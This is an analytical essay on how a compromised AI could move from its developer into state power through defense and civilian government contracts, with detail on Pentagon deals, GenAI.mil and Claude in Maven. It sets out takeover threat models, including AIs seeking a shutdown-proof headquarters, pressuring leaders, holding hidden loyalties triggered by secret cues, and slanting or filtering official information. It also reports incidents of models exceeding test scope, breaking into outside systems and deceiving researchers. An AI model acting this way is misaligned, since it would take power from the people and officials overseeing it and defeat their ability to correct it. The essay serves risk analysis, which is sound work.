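# Government and defense contracts as a channel from an AI developer into state power

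## How a compromised AI could pass from its developer to the state

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments buy access to these models. Civilian agencies use them for paperwork and analysis, and armed forces have used them in intelligence work and targeting. Some AI safety researchers, who study how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, see a particular danger in these sales. If something had gone wrong with the AI at the developer and nobody knew, the state would acquire the fault along with the product. The fault could spread further into the state through nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or direct command of the company, or through a joint project between the state and one or more companies.

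The same contracts also help the state learn about the company. A government can test what it buys, stop buying it, send inspectors or, in an extreme case, seize the company's computers and switch them off. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the AI gains power over the state before officials discover that it is compromised.

### Two forms of compromise

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, a photograph, or a page of code, into an output. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts gradually until the outputs score well. Engineers do not set the weights by hand and cannot yet confidently determine a model's purposes from them, so a model can have a fault its makers do not know about. Weights are ordinary data, so a developer can put a copy on a customer's computers, and anyone with a copy can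 run the model. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, such as running programs and sending messages, without a person approving each step.

A compromised developer is one whose models serve hidden goals, which may be the AI's own. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, typically because training rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. Much of the misalignment that researchers find is minor and fairly open, such as an agent cheating on a coding task. But to compromise its developer, a misaligned model must keep the same goal across situations and behave well enough, for long enough, that the developer continues to trust it.

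The AI may also serve the ends of someone who shaped it in secret, such as an executive or an intruder who got at the training data. The model then has a hidden loyalty, a trained disposition to serve some person, group or goal that it conceals from its users. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) calls this a "secret loyalty" and defines it in a way that researchers can measure. The model's outputs favor a specific actor more often than its baseline would, and the shift appears when the conversation contains a private "activation condition", which might be a name or a kind of document. Only the person who planted the condition needs to know what it is, and the model can seem normal until it appears.

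If a person has tampered with an AI to make it serve them, police can watch that person, a colleague can report them, and the training data may contain traces of the tampering. A misaligned AI is harder for a government to detect because it starts with no human accomplice and there is no record of anyone's intent. But it also starts without the government contacts that a well-connected executive may already have.

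### What the company has and what it lacks

The best-known case for taking such an AI seriously as a rival for power hardly involves government contracts. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) argues that AIs of roughly human ability could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Earlier writers had based the case on superintelligence, meaning abilities vastly beyond any human's. Holden Karnofsky helped lead Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, at the time and now works at Anthropic.

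His arithmetic draws on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, then the computing used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. It could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google, over 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

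Karnofsky's argument assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, and he leaves why for other essays. His headcount also depends on the ratio between the computing needed to train an AI and the computing needed to run it. If a copy took 100 times as much computing to run, the same resources would support about 3 million copies, which is still more than the US armed forces but far too few to rival the human population.

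Karnofsky grants that people could hinder the AIs by switching off the servers, but he argues that the AIs would look for an "AI headquarters", property where they could run without fear of shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them. The AIs might also fake normal work on the developer's own machines, or threaten political leaders into cooperating. If they already operated drones and other military equipment, they could defend a piece of territory, or "strike a deal with some government to enlist its help". He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of winning.

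Karnofsky treats government as one route among several, in an appendix he calls speculative. It deserves more attention. A developer has models, computers and money, but it has no soldiers, cannot make or suspend laws, and does not see most of what the intelligence services know. The state has armed force, legal authority and secret information, which are also what anyone would need to stop the developer. It can send soldiers to seize a data center or guard one, and it can order a shutdown or forbid one. Its secret information includes whatever the security services have learned about the developer. An AI with influence inside the state would therefore gain use of these powers and weaken its main obstacle. The doubt about Karnofsky's headcount strengthens this point, since an AI that can run fewer copies has more need of armed force that already exists.

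A compromised AI could influence the state without giving orders. For example, a model that drafts the assessments officials use to decide whether AI developers are dangerous could greatly help a compromised developer just by keeping those assessments mild.

### The five steps

Spelled out, the route from company to state looks like this:

1. The developer's AI serves hidden ends, and nobody at the company finds out.
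2. The state admits the AI, by buying it, by accepting it inside another contractor's product, or by taking over the company.
3. The AI gains a role in which its output affects official decisions or the use of force.
4. Officials fail to notice the fault, or notice it and fail to correct it.
5. The state fails to withdraw the AI, or to stop the developer, in time.

The argument fails if any of its five steps is false. Admission is the least doubtful, since governments announce many of their purchases, but it means little by itself, because a model that only checks travel claims has no power over the state. The model's role matters more, and roles vary in degree. An officer who approves a hundred machine-written summaries a day is formally in charge of them all, but may have read only a few. Withdrawal depends on how much the work relies on the model by the time someone wants to remove it.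 The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) was about contract terms, not a hidden fault, but it raised the relevant questions of how fast an agency can remove a model and whether a developer can alter one after delivery.

Selling to the government can also expose a compromised AI, because the state may examine the system closely and find the fault. It may then warn the developer, stop using the product, or use its legal powers against the company. A developer that sold nothing to the state might have escaped scrutiny for longer.

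Something like the first half of this happened in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. The institute published its findings on August 4 and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

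This is evidence that a state can find faults in a developer's model, but weaker evidence that it would find a hidden one. If a behavior appears in 9 out of 43 runs, and runs are independent, then 20 runs would show it at least once with a probability of about 99 percent. A hidden loyalty triggered only by a cue the testers do not have would not appear in those 20 runs, or in the next 2,000.

### Why the chances do not simply multiply

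It is tempting to put a probability on each of the five steps and multiply. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not an estimate. Give every step an even chance and suppose that the steps are independent, like five tosses of a coin. The chance that all five happen is then

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/32.

Now suppose that the AI is good at concealment. The skill that got it past the developer is the skill it needs against officials, who will often have less access to the model than its makers had. Take the extreme version, in which officials always miss a fault that the developer has missed. The fourth factor becomes 1, and the chance is

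1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/16.

The risk has doubled, though the AI is no more likely to have a fault in the first place. It could double again. A state that has noticed nothing has no safety reason to withdraw, and if it has no other reason either, the last factor also becomes 1 and the product is 1/8. (States do drop suppliers for other reasons, such as price or politics, so an unrelated quarrel might end the danger by luck.)

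Dependence can also lower the figure. If officials test a model much harder before they let it near weapons, their chance of missing the fault might fall from 1/2 to 1/4. With the other four steps back at 1/2, the product is 1/64. Estimates from the same starting point now range from 1/64 to 1/8, an eightfold spread that comes entirely from how the steps depend on one another.

Each factor must be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. For the fourth step, the relevant figure is therefore how often officials catch faults that the model's developers have already missed, rather than how often they catch faults in general.

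### The first step in 2026

Developers cannot yet reliably rule out hidden goals in their own models, although the outside evaluators who have looked most closely think the present risk is low. If developers could rule them out, the other four steps would matter much less.

Anthropic has published several reports on the question. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky co-wrote, rated the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It warned that the model may have recognized when it was being tested, which would make the tests less reliable, and that some misbehavior had gone undetected.

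Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both forms of compromise. Anthropic called severe misalignment that is unknown to the company and pervades a model "very unlikely", and rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. It gave four grounds for "very unlikely": experience with its earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models had received, and its alignment assessment, a battery of tests for unintended goals. On its own, each ground supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger verdict is reasonable if they would fail independently, but a model that conceals its goals well could make several of them fail together, which would be the coin-toss problem again, this time in the developer's own safety case.

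In METR's review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 20, 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

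The reason for the verdict matters more here than the verdict, since a model that is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe stops being safe as its capabilities grow, and those of frontier models are growing every month.

A fault can also go unnoticed for months when the AI isn't hiding it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering material for METR. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

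Anthropic's first explanation to the government was also wrong, or at least too favorable. In a letter to Congress, the company called such incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a line it later walked back, according to a critic's list discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In its own September assessment, the company judged the behavior misaligned. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Nothing here suggests bad faith, but officials who depend on a developer's account of its own models will sometimes get one that is early and flattering.

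Developers also use automated systems to monitor their own agents. In the spring of 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system. A similar exercise at OpenAI that fall included an employee of the research group Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests the opposite. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to bring out in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported the explanation of Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception and exceeded its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the Wall Street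 Journal, added that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers. A frontier developer thus found a fault in its own model and gave up a major release because of it, which is how the first step is supposed to fail.

How reassuring this is depends on what the tests would have missed. A model caught deceiving its testers is not yet good at deception. Training against a failed test may remove the fault, or it may only teach the model to pass. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that it is hard to tell which has happened when a company reports good alignment scores. She also found "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI might try to seize control. Shelving a model keeps it from customers, including governments, but may not take it off the company's own machines. For that reason, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined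 the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI run internally, where a compromised AI would be at work before any government had signed a contract to use it.

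## What governments have bought from AI developers

The second of the five steps, in which the state admits the AI, has already happened in the United States. By September 2026, more than half of the Pentagon's three million personnel had used a commercial frontier model at work. The military was also running such models on classified networks, which carry secret information and are separated from the public internet. Nobody has shown that any of these models serves a hidden purpose. If one did, the harm it could do would depend on what the government used it for, which outsiders know little about because the Pentagon has published few of its AI contracts.

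### The July 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had won its award a month earlier.

The ceiling is much higher than the sums on record. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement with a potential value of $1,999,999, about one percent of the ceiling. The listed end date has moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The site classifies the deal as a prototype "other transaction agreement", a kind of contract that Congress exempts from most ordinary federal purchasing rules so that the military can try new technology quickly. The company builds a trial version. If the trial succeeds and the original award was competitive, the Pentagon can order full production from the same company without a new competition,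 so a small prototype can lead to a large purchase.

The CDAO wanted the four companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", or sequences of work that AI agents carry out with some independence. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, pointed out that it did not specify the missions. Albon also noted that Grok, xAI's model, had recently made a series of racist and antisemitic comments after an update, and had at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI won the award despite this conspicuous fault. The Pentagon may have assumed that the company would fix the problem before soldiers used the model. That is reasonable when a fault is known, but it does not protect soldiers from faults that no one has found yet.

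The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) gave a fuller account of the agreements. It drew on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In the legible parts, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". Later versions of the contracts added more products, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

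All four companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon. They were to comment on its strategies for adopting frontier AI and brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Their engineers and policy experts would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or operation. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI and give briefings on how adversaries use it. In return, the companies could receive data for testing models on military tasks, the Pentagon's plans for AI, and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces.

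OpenAI's engineers may work closer to operations. An amended contract dated February 27, 2026 provides for them to embed with the military and help government staff install and use the company's system. They can work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies were "far more closely integrated" into the Pentagon's AI development than people had understood.

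This contact could help a compromised developer or help expose one. An engineer who sits beside military staff may be the first to notice a model behaving oddly. But under the contracts, the developers also forecast the risks of their own future models, so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. Her objection was to commercial bias. She thought the companies' forecasts had offered little evidence and had favored risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. The problem is worse with a compromised developer, because the staff who write the forecast do not know about the fault in the model and may have used that model to draft the forecast.

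### The any-lawful-use clause

AI developers normally set a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with a model. An any-lawful-use clause overrides that list, letting the government use the model for anything the law permits, whether or not the developer approves.

In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, setting out the Pentagon's AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". According to Defense One (2026), this means in practice that a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

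In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human instruction (Warren, 2026). The main restraint is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite this directive itself, and Warren asked whether it planned to.

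Surveillance raises a similar problem. The Pentagon buys large commercial data sets that include Americans' personal information. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) explained that AI can combine a person's location, finances, search history and other data into a detailed picture of their life, and that the law on doing this to Americans at scale is unclear.

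The Pentagon defends the clause by arguing that software it buys for defense must be available for all lawful purposes. The democratic case for this is that voters can remove a government but not a software company's executives. The case is even stronger if the developer might be compromised, because a company that can veto military operations has some power over the state, and anyone who secretly controlled the company would share that power.

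The clause also opens more jobs to the model, including jobs that a cautious developer would have ruled out. This second effect seems more important for misaligned AI, which would gain influence through the work it does, whereas executives have to exercise a contractual veto, usually in view of their lawyers and the customer. The veto might matter more to an executive with a secret plan. Anthropic refused the clause and lost its place on the Pentagon's networks, but its stated reasons were surveillance and autonomous weapons, not hidden faults in AI.

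Jessica Tillipman, who studies government purchasing, calls this way of setting rules "regulation by contract". In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), she argued that it may not be well suited to questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. One weakness is that contracts, unlike laws, may be kept from Congress. Warren wrote that by July 2026 the Pentagon had told Congress only that its classified AI agreements allowed "lawful operational use".

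Hegseth's memorandum also shortened the time available for finding faults. It directed officials to arrange for the military to get the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". It listed testing and certification among possible "blockers" to rapid deployment, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The sentence is ambiguous, and he may have meant alignment between government offices, but either way he was clearly telling officials to hurry. Thirty days is a short time to find faults, given that Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the break-ins by its own models.

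One provision of the same memorandum would make a bad model easier to remove. It requires program managers to build AI systems from modular parts with documented connections, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help.

### Models on classified networks

Until February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems. That month xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard and signed an agreement to use Grok in those systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement a few days later, on February 27, and Google followed in late April.

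OpenAI's deal is the best documented, because the company published part of the text. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract nevertheless allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". Its limit on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. On March 2 the parties added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

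OpenAI says it can enforce these limits because the model runs in the cloud and is not installed on devices such as drones. This makes autonomous weapons harder to build but does not rule them out, since a drone with a working data link could in principle consult a model in the cloud. OpenAI also keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers, programs that screen for forbidden uses, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances keep watch as well. These measures address misuse by the customer but would do much less about a compromised developer, since the developer runs the classifiers and employs the people keeping watch.

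There is dispute over how readily the military's version of the model should refuse requests. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a document from The Intercept's lawsuit, an expanded version of the 2025 prototype agreement labeled P00003. A separate form, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, three weeks before the classified deal, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with that label.

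OpenAI says that the document is an early draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the clause. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told the reporters to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon looked into it.

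OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording, which matters even if the company rejected it. A model that rarely refuses would probably need different training or settings from the public version. Outside evaluators mostly test versions close to the public one, so the more a military version differs from those, the less their tests reveal about it.

Google appears, from published reports, to have given up more control than OpenAI. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google accepted "all lawful use" and agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, terms first reported by The Information, a technology news site. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quoted more of the wording. The parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance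 or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized the restrictions as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight companies: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), the chipmaker NVIDIA, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, and a start-up called Reflection. The products of all eight would go onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 in the Pentagon's security ratings for cloud services. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), level 6 covers information up to secret and level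 7 covers highly restricted data. The article added that the Pentagon had not made clear how it would use the tools.

Reflection stands out in the group because it had not publicly released any AI model when Warren wrote in July. She asked how the Pentagon had chosen Reflection and what internal tests the Pentagon used to compare companies' models. When a supplier has not released a model, the government cannot draw on outside researchers' experience and has to rely on its own tests and the company's word.

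By September the military was using the newer suppliers' models. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported his view that users of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company had made it. Having several suppliers lets the Pentagon compare their models' answers and drop one supplier more easily, but it also means that undetected faults from more developers could reach its networks.

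### GenAI.mil

Most military users use AI through GenAI.mil, a web portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, until its dispute with Anthropic.

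Usage has grown quickly. Around 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. By May 2026, the Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million GenAI.mil users. On September 22, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million people had used it and about half a million were "power users" who seemed to rely on generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) also reports Mazol's plan to extend frontier models to the secret and top secret networks and to special access programs, which have even tighter restrictions.

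Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed a higher figure to a senior official. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the portal, so Mazol's figure was probably out of date, or the two officials were counting different things.

The portal is less powerful than these numbers may suggest. In Vincent's September report, an unnamed official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, which would let other software use a model. The official could not build agents with it or use it inside an email inbox. With a paid Claude subscription at home, the same person could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

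That complaint is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's figures. A senior official said in April that staff had used the portal to create 100,000 agents, and the May announcement put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Vincent's report includes a Navy photograph of sailors learning to build agents in July. The most likely explanation is that people use "agent" for very different things. OpenAI's product on the portal, for example, offers "custom GPTs", which in ChatGPT are saved sets of instructions and files for a repeated task. Someone who sets one up to fill in travel forms may well call it an agent, though it is much less capable than one that acts on its own. The Pentagon's count therefore shows how popular the portal is, but not much about how many of its AI systems can act without a person.

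GenAI.mil is used mostly for office work, such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Some of this work reaches people with power over the military. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one such use. Another official told Vincent that staff had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. The rule was partly meant to make staff learn the skill, but it also gives a model a chance to alter all the work they bring to that official.

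### Civilian agencies and the United Kingdom

Civilian agencies have bought the same models for nominal prices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced in August 2025 that each agency could buy a year of ChatGPT for $1. Anthropic then offered Claude for $1 to all three branches of government. Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* attributed the approval of all four models for government use to a White House order. By then, xAI had launched Grok for Government, which Dawn described as also available to state and local customers.

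The companies presumably set prices this low to get agencies used to relying on their models. An agency that has organized its work around a model for a year will find it harder to give up, which matters for the fifth step, withdrawal.

Sales to all three branches could also weaken oversight, because Congress and the courts are supposed to check the executive. Suppose an agency uses one company's model to draft a report to Congress, and a congressional office uses the same model to summarize it. If the model has a hidden tendency to play down some subject, it could do so in both the report and the summary, and the office's review would offer much less protection than an independent one.

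A cloud service normally needs a security authorization, usually through a program called FedRAMP, before an agency puts federal data on it. Assessors check things like encryption, access controls, record-keeping and the company's plans for a breach. The Pentagon's Impact Levels do a similar job for military data. These checks make it harder for an intruder to tamper with a model on government systems. But they assess how well a service protects information from outsiders, so a model with a hidden loyalty could pass them all.

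The British government has moved more gradually. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Neither is legally binding or commits the government to buy anything. Both describe areas where the government and the company might work together, including public services. They also provide for cooperation with the UK AI Security Institute, which later ran the Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercise, but they cannot compel a developer to show the institute anything. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its public services website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Britain has thus tied its early agreements to a body that tests models and has begun with a use in which a mistake would usually harm one person at a time, whereas the Pentagon began with prototypes for warfighting.

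### Three depths of use

These purchases give AI very different amounts of influence, and it helps to sort them by what the model can see and do.

The most limited use is the chat assistant. A person types a question or pastes in a document, the model returns text, and the person decides what to do with it. Most of GenAI.mil seems to work this way, as do the $1 subscriptions in their basic form. The model receives only what the user gives it, and it can affect what happens only by persuading or misleading that user.

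The number of users makes up for some of this weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the half-million power users sends ten requests a day, and that one request in 10,000 concerns a subject on which a compromised model would slant its answer, such as the regulation of its developer. That gives 500 opportunities for influence a day. But each answer goes to a person who may know the subject better than the model does, and a slant that appeared in many answers would give many people evidence of it.

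At the next level of integration, the government connects the model to its records. The model searches databases, sorts what it finds and passes a selection to an official. The July 2025 announcement shows that the Pentagon was already doing this with AI models built into data platforms such as Maven and Advana, an analytics system. DefenseScoop reported similar plans for OpenAI's first government work, which was to prototype tools for military health care, cyber defense and the analysis of data on purchasing programs. Hegseth's memorandum encouraged such connections by requiring military offices to catalog their data and to justify, within seven days, any refusal to share it with the CDAO.

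An official who uses such a tool can check what the model selected but rarely sees what it left out. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, describes AI as becoming part of how "operational knowledge is acquired, filtered, and acted upon". A model that filters knowledge can change a decision without giving advice, by leaving out a report that would have changed the official's mind.

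The deepest use is the agent that can act. Here the public evidence consists mostly of plans and bids. The 2025 awards were for agentic workflows, and Hegseth's memorandum set up a project called Agent Network to develop agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

The developers have differed on which military work they will accept. When the Pentagon held a contest for autonomous drone software, xAI was the only frontier developer to bid outright, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI limited its part to turning spoken commands into digital instructions and kept out of drone control and target selection. Google left a $100 million drone swarm program after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's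 *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, but later signed its classified agreement.

The third step of the argument requires the AI's output to affect official decisions or the use of force. An agent would meet this requirement most clearly, but the middle depth, a model connected to records, is enough if those records inform a consequential decision, such as whom to investigate or what to bomb. Such a model has a regular place in the decision, as Claude did in Maven. A chat assistant could meet the requirement only weakly, because its influence is scattered and depends on what users ask.

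## Claude in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system

Among known programs, Maven Smart System has brought a frontier model closest to the use of force. American commanders use it to find targets, choose weapons and order strikes. Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds the system, and Claude supplied its language abilities until the Pentagon began moving the work to other models in 2026. Claude came as part of Palantir's product, under a partnership that Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024, eight months before Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon. Whether a fault in Claude could have changed what the military bombed depends on what Claude did in the system and how well officers could check its work.

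### From sensor to strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. The fullest public account of the present system is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by a Washington think tank, which draws on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In outline, the software works like this:

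1. It gathers satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports onto one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review the labels.
3. Users sort and group the targets on a board whose columns follow the stages of an attack, a layout that Palantir compares to a Kanban board, the kind that offices use to track tasks.
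4. An algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for a target and ranks them. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. An officer picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand among eight or nine separate systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the most efficient targeting cell of the Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That saves a lot of labor, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

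Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), following Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes the older military procedure in which the software is used. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Several people therefore handle a target before any pilot hears of it, but they give less protection if they all rely on the same information, because they could all make the same mistake.

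### Where the language model comes in

Much of Maven is older than today's language models. Its computer-vision models found tanks in drone footage without needing Claude. A language model is useful for querying the data in plain English, or for turning thousands of detections into something a person can read. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models could help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, develop possible courses of action and find patterns over time. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an AI agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps. An unnamed official at the geospatial agency credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

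Accounts differ on whether Claude itself recommended targets, and no public document settles the question. According to Defense One, Claude did not recommend them directly, but was an add-on that helped coordinate Maven's other parts and served as a sophisticated interface for the operator. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post account that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both accounts may be right, since "the system" is Maven with Claude inside it, and another component may have produced the ranking.

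Even the milder account leaves Claude with some influence, because a summary of the night's detections can leave some of them out.

On every published account, a person still had to approve the strike. In a news story carried by LexisNexis, Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. But the approval can be a small step. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, from conversations with Palantir's representatives, that parts of the process can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

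A language model could also affect Maven by writing its code. CSIS raises the possibility that AI agents write and test some of the system's software, though neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed it. If a compromised model had written the function that ranks targets, it could still influence the rankings after being removed from the system.

### What is known about Venezuela and Iran

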